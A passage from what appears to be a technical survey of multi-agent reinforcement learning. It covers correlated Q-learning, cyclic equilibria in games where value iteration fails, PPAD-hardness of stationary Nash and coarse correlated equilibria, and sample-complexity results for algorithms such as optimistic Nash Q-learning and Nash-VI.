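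Random tie-breaking causes a problem when several best outcomes are next to each other. Suppose two players both get 1 in every cell of a 2 × 2 game except the lower right, where they get 0. From the upper left, either player can switch alone without loss, but if both switch at once they get 0. Under plain adaptive play, this keeps happening. Wang and Sandholm therefore add a bias. If a player's sample contains a best joint action, and the others' actions throughout the sample match a single best joint action, the player repeats its own part of the most recent best joint action instead of breaking the tie at random.

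The players must also learn the game while they coordinate. They estimate the rewards and transition probabilities, compute Q-values from them, and count a joint action as one of the best if its estimated value is within a margin ε of the highest. The margin shrinks to zero, but it must do so more slowly than the estimation errors, which are eventually at most a constant times √(log log t / t), where t is the number of steps. If the margin shrank like 1/t, for example, noise would keep excluding joint actions that are truly tied for best.

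Wang and Sandholm prove that n players converge with probability one to an optimal Nash equilibrium in any common-payoff stochastic game if m ≥ (n + 2)k and the margin is suitable. They first show that after some finite time, every player's virtual games are correct and stay correct. From then on, the players can always reach a best outcome through a short series of best responses, and the bias keeps them there once they have settled on it. Exploration decreases over time, so it doesn't disturb the result in the limit.

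It was the first algorithm with this guarantee. It requires players to observe one another's actions, store values for every joint action and have no conflicting interests. The theorem doesn't limit how long learning takes, and the players never find out that they have finished. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* later removed the need to observe other players' actions. Its players see only the state, their own actions and their own costs, and the algorithm still converges to a team optimum.

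### Correlated Q-learning

Greenwald and Hall (2003), in *Correlated Q-Learning*, kept the general-sum setting and replaced the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one. The players still need everyone's tables. At the next state they find a correlated equilibrium P of the stage game, and player i uses the value

Vᵢ(s) = Σ P(a) Qᵢ(s, a), summing over all joint actions a.

They can find P by solving the linear program used earlier for chicken, with Q-values as the payoffs. This avoids the slow search for a Nash equilibrium, but there are usually many correlated equilibria, so Greenwald and Hall proposed four rules for selecting one.

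| Rule | What it maximises | Players' payoffs in chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of all players' payoffs | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Egalitarian | The lowest payoff of any player | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Republican | The highest payoff of any player | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
| Libertarian | Each player's own payoff, separately | Each selects its own 7, and both dare |

The utilitarian rule requires solving one linear program. The egalitarian rule adds an unknown t, requires every player's payoff to be at least t, and maximises t. For the republican rule, one can solve a program for each player and keep the solution with the highest payoff. The libertarian rule also uses a program for each player, but each player follows its own solution, so the combined strategies may not be an equilibrium.

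The other three rules can still fail to determine each player's value. The republican rule produces a tie in chicken. The utilitarian rule fixes the total but sometimes not each player's share, and the egalitarian rule fixes the worst-off player's value but can leave the other players' values open. The players need another rule to break ties, or a central computer that chooses for all of them.

Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005), in a later report also called *Correlated Q-Learning*, prove that some versions converge to stationary correlated equilibrium policies in zero-sum and common-payoff games. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can secure at least the value of the game by ignoring its recommendations, so every correlated equilibrium gives exactly that value. In a common-payoff game, the utilitarian rule selects the largest entry in the table. Correlated Q-learning therefore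 uses the same values as minimax-Q in two-player zero-sum games and, under the utilitarian rule, the same values as Friend-Q in common-payoff games.

For other general-sum games, the only evidence that the algorithm converged came from tests. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich report that it learned correlated equilibrium policies on a standard set of games. Shoham and colleagues noted in 2003 that in these simulations it seemed to end up at equilibria in which the players did not correlate at all. If so, the tests showed that the algorithm could find an equilibrium, but not that correlation helped much.

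Later tests were less favourable. *Multiagent Learning in Games* (Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues, 2005) reports experiments with value iteration, which applies the same updates to a game with known rules. The experiments used random two-player games with one to ten states, two or three actions per player and a discount factor of 3/4. The policies did not always converge, and some ended in a repeating cycle. The egalitarian rule also produced a cycle in grid game 1, where Nash Q-learning had always converged.

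A calculation for grid game 2 shows how such a cycle can arise. A public coin toss there gives each player 0.48, but it is an equilibrium only if the players toss once and keep to the result after any collision. Correlated Q-learning has no such memory, because it gives new recommendations at every visit to a state. With a new toss each time, the egalitarian rule behaves as follows:

1. Suppose a return to the start is worth nothing. The rule selects the fair coin toss, so the start is now worth 0.48 to each player.
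2. A collision now leads back to a state worth 0.48, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.48 = 0.384. This is more than the 0.32 that a player gets by moving up while the other takes the safe route. Both players now prefer to move towards cell 2 whatever the other does. The only correlated equilibrium is a certain collision, and the value of the start falls to 0.384.
3. A collision is now worth only 0.8 × 0.384 = 0.307, so moving up is again better than colliding. The rule returns to the coin toss and the value to 0.48.

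The value then alternates between 0.48 and 0.384 forever, even though the game has a stationary correlated equilibrium. *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Correlated Equilibrium Policies* (Greenwald and Zinkevich, 2005) proves that every finite stochastic game has one, which also follows from the existence of stationary Nash equilibria. In grid game 2, the players can each get 0.40 from a scheme that sends both of them towards cell 2 half the time and otherwise lets one of them, chosen with equal probability, take the safe route. The egalitarian rule never selects this scheme, because the coin toss looks better whenever a return to the start is worth 0.40. Other rules avoid this cycle, but later counterexamples showed that changing the rule does not help in general.

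Correlated Q-learning also requires a correlating device to deliver the recommendations. Shoham and colleagues accept that one may assume such a device, but see no reason to expect players to have the particular signal that the computed equilibrium requires. A designer who controls all the players can supply this signal, but competing firms may not have a suitable one, and the values then represent rewards they cannot obtain.

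### Relaxing the constraints

The same algorithm can use coarse correlated equilibria (CCE) if its linear program uses the weaker CCE inequalities. Every correlated equilibrium is also a CCE, so for a given stage game the maximum total payoff can rise but not fall.

In Moulin and Vial's game, the only correlated equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. The utilitarian rule with coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) constraints chooses between the centre cell, with payoffs (7, 2), and the lower-right cell, with payoffs (2, 7). An equal mix of the two gives each player 4.5 on average. A player who instead commits to a fixed action in advance can get at most 3.5, so the equal mix is a CCE.

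The relaxation can also create a selection problem where none existed. In the same game, the centre cell can have any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, and the total payoff is always 9. The row player's payoff ranges from 3.25 to 5.75, so the utilitarian rule now needs a tie-breaker. The higher payoffs still depend on players committing before they hear their recommendations, and in a stochastic game they would have to commit at every state where a player could gain by disobeying.

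If the tables and strategies converge, no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore its recommendations at some or all of the states. But CCE constraints don't make the tables more likely to converge. In step 2 of the cycle in grid game 2, moving towards cell 2 is strictly better than every other action. If a scheme sometimes recommended another action, a player would gain by committing to move towards cell 2. The only CCE therefore again makes a collision certain, and the cycle continues.

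Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues describe a different way to reach CCEs in repeated games. If every player ensures that no fixed action would have earned it noticeably more on average, the players' joint history of play approaches the set of CCEs. No player needs to solve a linear program or see another player's rewards. This result covers games with a single state, and the players can't control which CCE they approach.

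### Is equilibrium the right goal?

The algorithms so far differ in how they value a state, but most of their designers judged them by whether they reached an equilibrium. In their 2003 survey, Shoham and colleagues questioned that standard. A player has a reason to follow the strategy Minimax-Q learns, because a minimax strategy guarantees a certain payoff. They wrote that a Nash equilibrium strategy has "no prescriptive force", since it is a best response only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium. They also doubted that an equilibrium of each stage game was the relevant goal for players who meet repeatedly.

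Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate the second point with a repeated game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In a single round, Down is always better than Up for the row player, and the column player's best response to Down is Left. The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game therefore gives the players 2 and 1, and Nash Q-learning would use it at every step. But if the row player keeps choosing Up despite its lower immediate payoff, a column player who learns from experience will switch to Right, and both players will do better, getting 3 and 2. In chicken, a driver who always dares can similarly teach a learning opponent to swerve.

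The 2003 survey by Shoham and colleagues distinguishes four goals for research on learning with several players: describing how people learn, letting a designer control many agents without a central plan, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another, and designing an agent that does well against a given class of opponents. They favoured the last goal, and could not fit Nash Q-learning or its descendants into any of the four. Minimax-Q does fit, because it is a good design for an agent whose opponent has opposing interests.

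*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) extended the study of equilibria of learning rules from repeated to stochastic games. Its algorithm lets players cooperate when they all use it, and selfish learners cannot exploit it. Unlike in Hu and Wellman's work, each player's strategy is its way of learning rather than the policy it has learned by the end.

In 2006, Shoham and colleagues answered their own 2003 objection by adding a fifth goal, which they called computational. It is to use a learning process to calculate a property of a game, such as an equilibrium. Their example is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 for computing equilibria of zero-sum games. They said such methods are usually not the fastest but can be easy to understand and program. They also softened their criticism of equilibrium, saying that it is more informative when the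 stage game is simple and the players repeat it many times, and that approximate equilibria had helped people write strong poker programs.

Nash Q-learning fits this fifth goal well, though they did not say so, because one computer that simulates all the players can satisfy the algorithm's demanding assumptions about them. An equilibrium can also be useful to a learner whose main aim is something else. Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME algorithm adapts to the other players when their strategies appear to be fixed and otherwise falls back on an equilibrium computed beforehand.

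Under this defence, the algorithm should be judged by whether it finds an equilibrium and how long it takes compared with other methods, not by how much it would earn against an unfamiliar opponent.

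## 2000 to 2022: games that defeat value iteration, and hardness results

As a way of computing an equilibrium, Nash Q-learning can fail for two reasons. Its updates may not lead to an equilibrium, even when the players know the rules and there is no sampling noise, or the equilibrium may be hard to compute by any method. Bowling's counterexample refuted a lemma about the updates, but the algorithm still converged in that game, so the counterexample established neither problem. Later research showed that both problems occur.

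### Games with a last step

Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2000), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, studied value iteration for general-sum games. They began with two-player games that end after a fixed number of steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the end:

1. At the last step, the stage game at each state consists of the immediate rewards. Pick a Nash equilibrium of it, using any selection rule.
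2. One step earlier, add to each immediate reward the expected equilibrium payoff at the next state, and pick an equilibrium of the resulting game.
3. Continue back to the first step.

The chosen strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, whatever the selection rule. The proof is by induction. If the strategies for all later steps are in equilibrium, no player gains by deviating later, and the payoffs in the current stage game are the true totals that follow each joint action. Since the players use an equilibrium of that stage game, no player gains by deviating now either.

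This argument doesn't need a contraction because the algorithm solves each stage game only once, when its entries are final. Equilibrium payoffs can still jump when the entries change slightly, but the entries don't change after the game is solved. The strategies it produces depend on both the state and the number of steps left. The running time grows with the square of the number of states, not counting the time spent solving the stage games.

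For games with too many states to list, Kearns and colleagues replaced the exact average over next states with an average over a small random sample of them. The computation needed to choose a move then doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 100 samples per joint action and five steps left, the search tree has about 10 billion branches. Both players must also use the same run of the algorithm, because two runs with different samples can select different equilibria.

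An infinite horizon has no last step to start from, so value iteration begins with arbitrary values and repeats the update. This works only if the influence of those starting values fades. Kearns and colleagues proved that it does fade if each player uses its minimax value. For Nash equilibria, they announced a counterexample that holds for every fixed selection rule. At infinitely many rounds of that game, the strategies are not even approximately in equilibrium. They left the game to a longer version of the paper, but five years later Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman published a very small game with the same behaviour in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005).

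### A game with two states

Player 1 moves in state 1 and player 2 moves in state 2. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Who moves | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player who always keeps gets 1 at every step, for a total of 4. Whether sending is better depends on the other player.

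- If player 2 always keeps, state 2 is worth 12 to player 1. Sending is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9, so player 1 sends.
- If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets about 5.14 by always sending too, so player 2 sends.
- If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending, so player 1 keeps.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets nothing by sending, so player 2 keeps.

Player 2 wants to match player 1's action, while player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2. No pair of fixed actions satisfies both, so a stationary equilibrium has to be randomised. Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium", and prove that each has exactly one stationary equilibrium. Only one player moves at a time and both see the state, so the players are not randomising for the usual reason, which is to make a simultaneous move hard to predict.

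In equilibrium, each player is indifferent between keeping and sending. Player 1 gets 4 by keeping, so sending must also be worth 4, which makes state 2 worth 4/0.75 = 16/3 to player 1. State 2 is worth 3 to player 1 when player 2 sends and 7 when player 2 keeps. If player 2 sends with probability q, then 7 − 4q = 16/3, so q = 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3.

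Value iteration never finds this equilibrium. Suppose all values start at zero. In the first round both players keep, because an immediate reward of 1 is more than 0. State 2 is now worth 3 to player 1, so in the second round player 1 sends, which is worth 2.25, while keeping is worth 1.75. State 1 is then worth 3.75 to player 2, so in the third round player 2 sends too, because sending is worth 2.81 and keeping 2.31. That makes state 2 worth only 1.69 to player 1, who goes back to keeping in the fourth round, and player 2 does the same in the fifth. The same five pairs of actions then repeat forever.

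Choosing when to stop doesn't help, because if the players adopt any of these pairs as a permanent policy, one player can gain at least 1.14 by changing its action.

Value iteration cycles in this game because, after t rounds, it has computed the best first move for a game with t steps, and that move never stops depending on t. With a single decision-maker, t eventually stops making a meaningful difference to the first move.

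### Cyclic equilibria

The repeating policies form a different kind of equilibrium, in which the players cycle through the five pairs of actions in the reverse of the order in which value iteration produces them. The table gives each player's value in state 1 and then in state 2.

| Stage | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's values | Player 2's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep | 5.19, 8.13 | 2.62, 4.37 |
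| 2 | Keep | Keep | 5.59, 6.84 | 3.49, 4.49 |
| 3 | Keep | Send | 6.12, 5.12 | 4.66, 4.66 |
| 4 | Send | Send | 6.82, 4.57 | 6.21, 4.71 |
| 5 | Send | Keep | 6.10, 9.10 | 6.28, 4.28 |

No player gains by deviating at any stage. At stage 5, for example, player 1 sends, which would normally tempt player 2 to send as well. But sending would take play to state 1 at stage 1, when player 1 has gone back to keeping. Sending would therefore be worth 0.75 × 2.62 = 1.96 to player 2, while keeping is worth 4.28.

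Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. The players need a shared clock to follow it, but they don't need to remember or punish each other's past actions. At every stage of the cycle, each player also gets more in its own state than the 4 it would get in the stationary equilibrium.

*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) proves that value iteration with the utilitarian selection rule finds a cyclic equilibrium in every NoSDE game, from any starting values. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (1997) had already described a three-player game whose only equilibria are cyclic, in *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. That game can't use ordinary discounting, because discounting would guarantee a stationary equilibrium.

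Some cycles are extremely long. Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in a talk also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, analysed a game in which players A and B take turns choosing whether to quit or pass. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. The cycle has 4 stages when γ = 2/3, 8 when γ = 0.9 and 693,149 when γ = 0.999999. A prefers waiting for the 2 to taking the 1 as long as the discounted value of the 2 is greater than 1. When γ = 0.999999, it takes about 693,147 steps for discounting to halve the 2.

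### Why the Q-table is not enough

Even a perfect Q-table wouldn't solve the two-state game. In its stationary equilibrium, the Q-values are as follows.

| State and action | Player 1's Q-value | Player 2's Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

In both states, the player who moves is indifferent between keep and send, so every mix of the two is an equilibrium of the stage game. Only one pair of probabilities is an equilibrium of the whole game, and the table doesn't determine which.

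Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2005) demonstrate this in *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* with a family of games. Each game adds the same number x to player 1's reward for sending in state 1 and to player 1's reward when player 2 keeps in state 2. For any x between −1 and 7/4, the game still has a single stationary equilibrium, with the same Q-table as above. But the value of state 2 to player 1 is 16/3 − 4x/3, so player 2 must send with probability 5/12 + x/3, which rises from 5/12 at x = 0 to 3/4 at x = 1.

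An algorithm that derives its policy from the Q-table alone must give the same policy for both games, so it is wrong in at least one of them. For example, if the players use the equilibrium of the original game when x = 1, player 1 expects about 6.51 from state 1 but could get 7.05 by always sending.

Zinkevich and colleagues mention storing the state values along with the Q-values as a possible solution, but they knew of no algorithm that did this. For example, if player 1's value for state 2 is known to be 4, the equation 7 − 4q = 4 gives q = 3/4.

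The result applies to Nash Q-learning as well as to value iteration. Nash Q-learning updates its tables in small steps based on samples, so the tables need not follow the same five-round cycle and might settle down. If they did, and each player clearly preferred one action in the state where it moves, the players' choices would also settle down and form a deterministic stationary equilibrium, which this game doesn't have. So if the tables settle down, at least one player must be left with a tie between actions, and its table doesn't contain the information needed to break that tie correctly.

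Replacing the Nash equilibrium with a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) doesn't help when only one player has a choice in the stage game. The CCE condition requires the mover to do at least as well as with any fixed action, so the mover can use only actions with the highest Q-value. All three rules therefore assign the state its value under the mover's best action, and they produce the same cycle. Friend-or-Foe Q-learning converges, but to the wrong answer. Two players who use the Friend rule both send forever, and player 1 gets 0 after expecting 9 from state 1. Under the Foe rule both keep, although player 1 could get 9 by sending.

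Zinkevich and colleagues also tested how often value iteration fails in random games. They generated 1,000 turn-taking games with random rewards and transitions for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Of the games in which value iteration did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The rest had one, but value iteration did not find it.

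The failures were more common when both players moved at once. The researchers tried eight selection rules on 100 random games with ten states and three actions per player. In 26 of them, no rule led to a stationary equilibrium. This share rose with the number of states, probably because a cycle in one small part of a game is enough to prevent convergence. Time-dependent policies made a large practical difference, since the utilitarian rule for correlated equilibria reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

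### How hard is a Nash equilibrium to compute?

One family of algorithms fails on the two-state game, but a person can solve it with a little algebra. Hardness results cover every possible algorithm and describe how computing time must grow with the size of the game.

For Nash equilibria, the relevant class of problems is PPAD. A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be efficiently translated into a search for the end of a path in an enormous network made up only of separate paths and loops. A short program can find the neighbours of any point, and one end of a path is known. The task is to find another end, which must exist because every path has two ends, but the path between them may be exponentially long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows such a path, so it always reaches an equilibrium but can take a very long time.

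A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem or proved that none exists.

Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, summarise the results for one-shot games. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, together with Chen, Deng and Teng, showed that computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. With more players, finding a sufficiently accurate approximation is also PPAD-complete. Nash Q-learning must solve such a problem at every step. This is manageable with five actions per player, but the worst-case computation grows quickly with the number of actions.

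A one-shot game is a stochastic game with a single state, so computing a stationary Nash equilibrium of a stochastic game is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, and Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is still in PPAD. Because the problem is already PPAD-hard with one state, it is PPAD-complete.

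### Hardness when players take turns

Turn-taking games do not have this simple source of hardness, because solving a stage game only requires finding the mover's best action. If the game has a fixed number of steps, backward induction gives a time-dependent Nash equilibrium in polynomial time.

Jin and colleagues showed that approximating a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if each player controls only one state and has nonzero rewards in at most four states. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2.

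Both proofs build games that imitate electronic circuits. Each value in the circuit is the probability that some player chooses action 1 in some state, and a few extra states with suitable rewards act as a logic gate. In a simplified gate, player 1 chooses action 1 in state s with probability p. Player 2 gets a reward of 1 there if player 1 chooses action 1, and nothing otherwise. In another state, player 2 can take a reward of 1/4 and end the game, or move to s. With a discount factor of 1/2, moving to s is worth p/2, so player 2 moves there if p is above 1/2 and takes the 1/4 if p is below it. Player 2 therefore copies player 1's more likely action if moving to s counts as action 1, and reverses it if taking the 1/4 counts as action 1.

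In these terms, the two-state game is a copying gate and a reversing gate joined in a loop, whose only consistent solution is a pair of intermediate probabilities. A large circuit can have many interacting loops of this kind, and finding values that satisfy every gate at once is PPAD-hard. A stationary equilibrium of the corresponding game would give those values.

With only two players, different gates may require conflicting rewards for the same player. Daskalakis and colleagues rearrange the circuit to prevent this.

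### Why the hardness carries over to CCE

A stationary CCE of a stochastic game assigns each state a distribution over joint actions, and the players draw from it afresh at every visit. No player can gain by committing instead to its own policy before play begins. In a turn-taking game, only the mover's action has any effect, so drawing the players' actions independently, with the same individual probabilities, changes nobody's payoffs. These independent policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. An algorithm that found stationary CCEs quickly would also find stationary Nash equilibria of turn-taking games quickly, so computing a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard too.

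A linear program can find a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a single stage game because the payoffs are known. In a stochastic game, the payoffs include the values of later states, which depend on the unknown action probabilities in those states. The constraints then contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear.

The difficulty disappears when the game has a fixed number of steps, because backward induction computes the later values before it reaches a state. Lecture notes from MIT show that solving each stage game to within ε gives a time-dependent CCE that is accurate to within εH in a game with H steps.

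| Equilibrium | One stage game | Fixed number of steps, time-dependent policies | Infinite discounted game, stationary policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard, but polynomial if players take turns | PPAD-hard, even if players take turns |
| CCE | Polynomial | Polynomial | PPAD-hard, even if players take turns |

Discounting makes the middle column relevant to infinite-horizon games too. If rewards are at most 1 and the values are scaled to the same range, ignoring everything after log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps changes the values by at most ε. With γ = 0.75 and ε = 0.01, that is 19 steps. The hardness therefore comes from requiring the players to behave the same way at every visit to a state, not from the infinite horizon by itself. Later algorithms avoid it by dropping that requirement.

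Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem has two versions. If the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state, finding even an approximate equilibrium with some small constant error is PPAD-hard. If the conditions need to hold only on average over the starting states, the proof requires the allowed error to shrink as the number of states grows, and hardness with a constant error depends on an unproved conjecture called "PCP for PPAD".

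These results limit what any version of Nash Q-learning can achieve. If a version reliably learned approximate stationary equilibria of general-sum games in polynomial time, running it on a simulated game would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time (with some chance of error if the learning is random). The same applies to correlated Q-learning and its CCE variant. But the results concern the worst case, so these algorithms could still succeed quickly in most games that people care about, or converge slowly in all of them. Jin and colleagues also found that turn-taking games are easy when each player receives rewards in only one state, which it controls, and those rewards all have the same sign.

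### Results from 2023 to 2026

More recently, Hansen and Nie proved that finding an exact stationary Nash equilibrium of a two-player turn-taking game is also in PPAD. They gave the first explicit error for which approximation is hard. With payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any allowed error below about 0.0006. Their hardness result doesn't cover an error of 1%, which might be good enough in practice.

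Hansen and Nie found three-player turn-taking games whose only stationary Nash equilibrium involves irrational probabilities, so no algorithm can write it exactly as fractions. With four players, computing an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, a problem whose complexity has been open for decades.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) showed that CCEs can be hard to compute even in games where they don't amount to Nash equilibria, a question the turn-taking proofs had left open. The result covers two-player games in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects which state comes next. Finding an approximate stationary CCE in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player.

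The players' choices in these games can be correlated. In one of Farina and colleagues' examples, the second player gets 1 for matching the controller's action. At one state, the CCE has both choose action 1 with probability 1/5 and both choose action 0 otherwise, so they always match. If they randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time, and the second player could raise that to 80% by always choosing action 0. Removing the correlation from this CCE therefore doesn't produce a Nash equilibrium.

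In games with a single controller, a small change to the definition makes the problem easy again. Farina and colleagues show that the players can efficiently learn a CCE in which one shared random draw at the start, like the coin toss in grid game 2, fixes a stationary policy for everyone. Computing a CCE is hard only in the version where the players make a new draw at each visit to a state.

A few structured games remain tractable. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) covers games in which players interact in pairs along a network and their rewards sum to zero. Value iteration is a contraction if the network is a star, with one central player connected to all the others. For other networks, computing a stationary equilibrium is intractable in general.

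In October 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still presented the cyclic games and the PPAD-hardness of stationary CCEs as the state of knowledge. It concludes that dynamic programming, which includes value iteration, has no counterpart for general-sum games with several states. This is too broad for games with a last step, because backward induction is dynamic programming and works there with any selection rule. For stationary policies in infinite games, the conclusion fits the counterexamples and the hardness results.

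## 2020 to 2026: sample guarantees and the move to coarse correlated equilibria

Hu and Wellman's theorem applies only in the limit of infinitely many visits, and only if every stage game has an unusual structure. From 2020, researchers turned to games with a fixed number of steps and asked how many times the players must play before nobody can gain much by deviating. For general-sum games with many players, most of the resulting algorithms learn a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), because finding a Nash equilibrium can require far too much data and computation.

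### From limits to sample counts

A limit theorem treats the numbers of states, actions and steps as constants, so it can't show how much more data a larger problem needs. Chen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning theory shifted to finite-sample results in the past one to two decades, and that complete results still exist only for fairly basic settings.

Most of the new results for games use the same setting. The players repeatedly play a game of H steps, and each run is an episode. There are S states, player i has Aᵢ actions, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no player can earn more than H in an episode. Rewards are not discounted, and policies may depend on the step. The players' policies are an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its expected total reward from the starting state by more than ε. A typical theorem gives a number of episodes after which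 an algorithm outputs such policies with high probability. The formulas below omit constants and logarithms.

A fixed number of steps removes the feedback loops that defeat value iteration, because errors can only travel backwards from the last step. The players still learn all the steps at once, however, so early targets rely on poor estimates of later values. To make these early targets fade, the algorithms use the step size

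αₜ = (H + 1) / (H + t)

at the t-th visit. With H = 10, the hundredth target gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 under the ordinary average. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, use the fact that the weights a single target carries, added up over all later visits, come to exactly 1 + 1/H. Errors therefore grow by at most this factor each time they move back a step, and by a factor of less than 2.72 over the whole episode. With a step size of 1/t, the sum of these weights would keep growing with the number of visits.

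### Optimistic Nash Q-learning

Bai, Jin and Yu used this step size in a version of Nash Q-learning for two-player zero-sum games. One player tries to maximise the total reward and has A actions. The other tries to minimise it and has B actions. For each step, state and joint action, the algorithm keeps an upper estimate, which starts at H, and a lower estimate, which starts at 0. At each step of an episode, it does the following:

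1. Draw a joint action from the current distribution for this state.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Move the upper estimate towards r + V⁺(s′) + β and the lower one towards r + V⁻(s′) − β, where V⁺ and V⁻ are the upper and lower values of the next state.
4. Compute a CCE of the stage game in which the maximiser's payoffs are the upper estimates and the minimiser's losses are the lower estimates.
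5. Average both sets of estimates over this CCE to get new values V⁺(s) and V⁻(s).

The bonus β is proportional to √(H³/t), where t is the number of visits. It biases each player's estimates in that player's favour. A joint action that nobody has tried looks worth H to the maximiser and 0 to the minimiser, so both have a reason to try it. Hu and Wellman had to assume that the players would try every joint action in every state infinitely often, whereas here the bonus leads them to explore.

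The number of episodes follows from adding up the bonuses. At any one step, SAB table entries share K visits, and the bonuses for these visits add up to at most about √(H³SABK). Over H steps the total is √(H⁵SABK), which averages √(H⁵SAB/K) per episode. This is also roughly the average gap between V⁺ and V⁻ at the starting state. The gap falls to ε after about

H⁵SAB / ε² episodes.

Halving ε therefore takes four times as many episodes. Bai and colleagues compare the number of episodes with a lower bound of H³S(A + B)/ε² for any algorithm.

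Although the game is zero-sum, the two players use different estimates, so the stage game in step 4 is general-sum until the estimates are equal. This makes it harder to solve than a zero-sum game. An earlier algorithm, VI-ULCB, computed a Nash equilibrium of this stage game, which is a PPAD-complete problem. Finding a CCE requires only a linear program. Qiaomin Xie and three coauthors proposed using a CCE here.

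### From a CCE to a Nash equilibrium

The algorithm still finds a Nash equilibrium because of a special property of zero-sum games. Suppose the upper and lower estimates have met at a single table Q, whose minimax value is v. Let P be a CCE of this stage game, and let μ and ν be the maximiser's and minimiser's own action probabilities under P. Then

- the average of Q under P is at least what the maximiser could get from any fixed action against ν, and the best of those actions gives at least v;
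- the average of Q under P is at most what the minimiser could hold the reward to with any fixed action against μ, and the best of those actions holds it to at most v.

The average must therefore be exactly v. The maximiser can guarantee itself at least v by playing μ, and the minimiser can hold it to at most v by playing ν, so the two players are in a Nash equilibrium if they draw their actions independently from μ and ν.

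In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a mediator picks one of the six non-tied outcomes with equal probability. This is a CCE because each player breaks even on average and no fixed action would do better. The players' choices are linked, since they never tie. But each player uses the three actions equally often, and if both did so independently, they would be playing the Nash equilibrium.

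In general-sum games, players who independently follow their own parts of a CCE may not be in a Nash equilibrium. Under the best correlated equilibrium of chicken, each driver dares a quarter of the time. If both drivers dared independently at that rate, each would average about 5.06, and either could get 5.25 by switching to always daring. An algorithm that computes CCEs for general-sum games must therefore keep the correlation between players' actions or give up its equilibrium guarantee.

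Accurate values also do not guarantee that the latest episode's policies are close to equilibrium. Bai and colleagues instead build the final policy from the whole training history. A player picks a past episode at random and plays its policy from that episode for one step. After seeing the joint action, it looks up earlier visits to the same table entry, samples one using the weights the learning rule gave them, and continues with its policy from that visit. This reproduces the mixture of experiences behind each estimate. The two players can do this independently, but they must store policies from every episode.

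Nash-VI, introduced in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020), avoids this storage. It estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them before each episode. For small ε, it needs H³SAB/ε² episodes and outputs a policy that depends only on the current state and step. Both algorithms have guarantees on how much data is enough, which the older theory lacked, but these cover only two-player zero-sum games, where minimax-Q already converged.

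### Multi-Nash-VI

Liu and colleagues also extended their method to any number of players with any rewards. Multi-Nash-VI keeps upper and lower estimates for each player, and before every episode it works backwards from the last step:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the number of times each joint action has led to each next state.
2. Compute each player's upper and lower estimates for every joint action, adding or subtracting a bonus.
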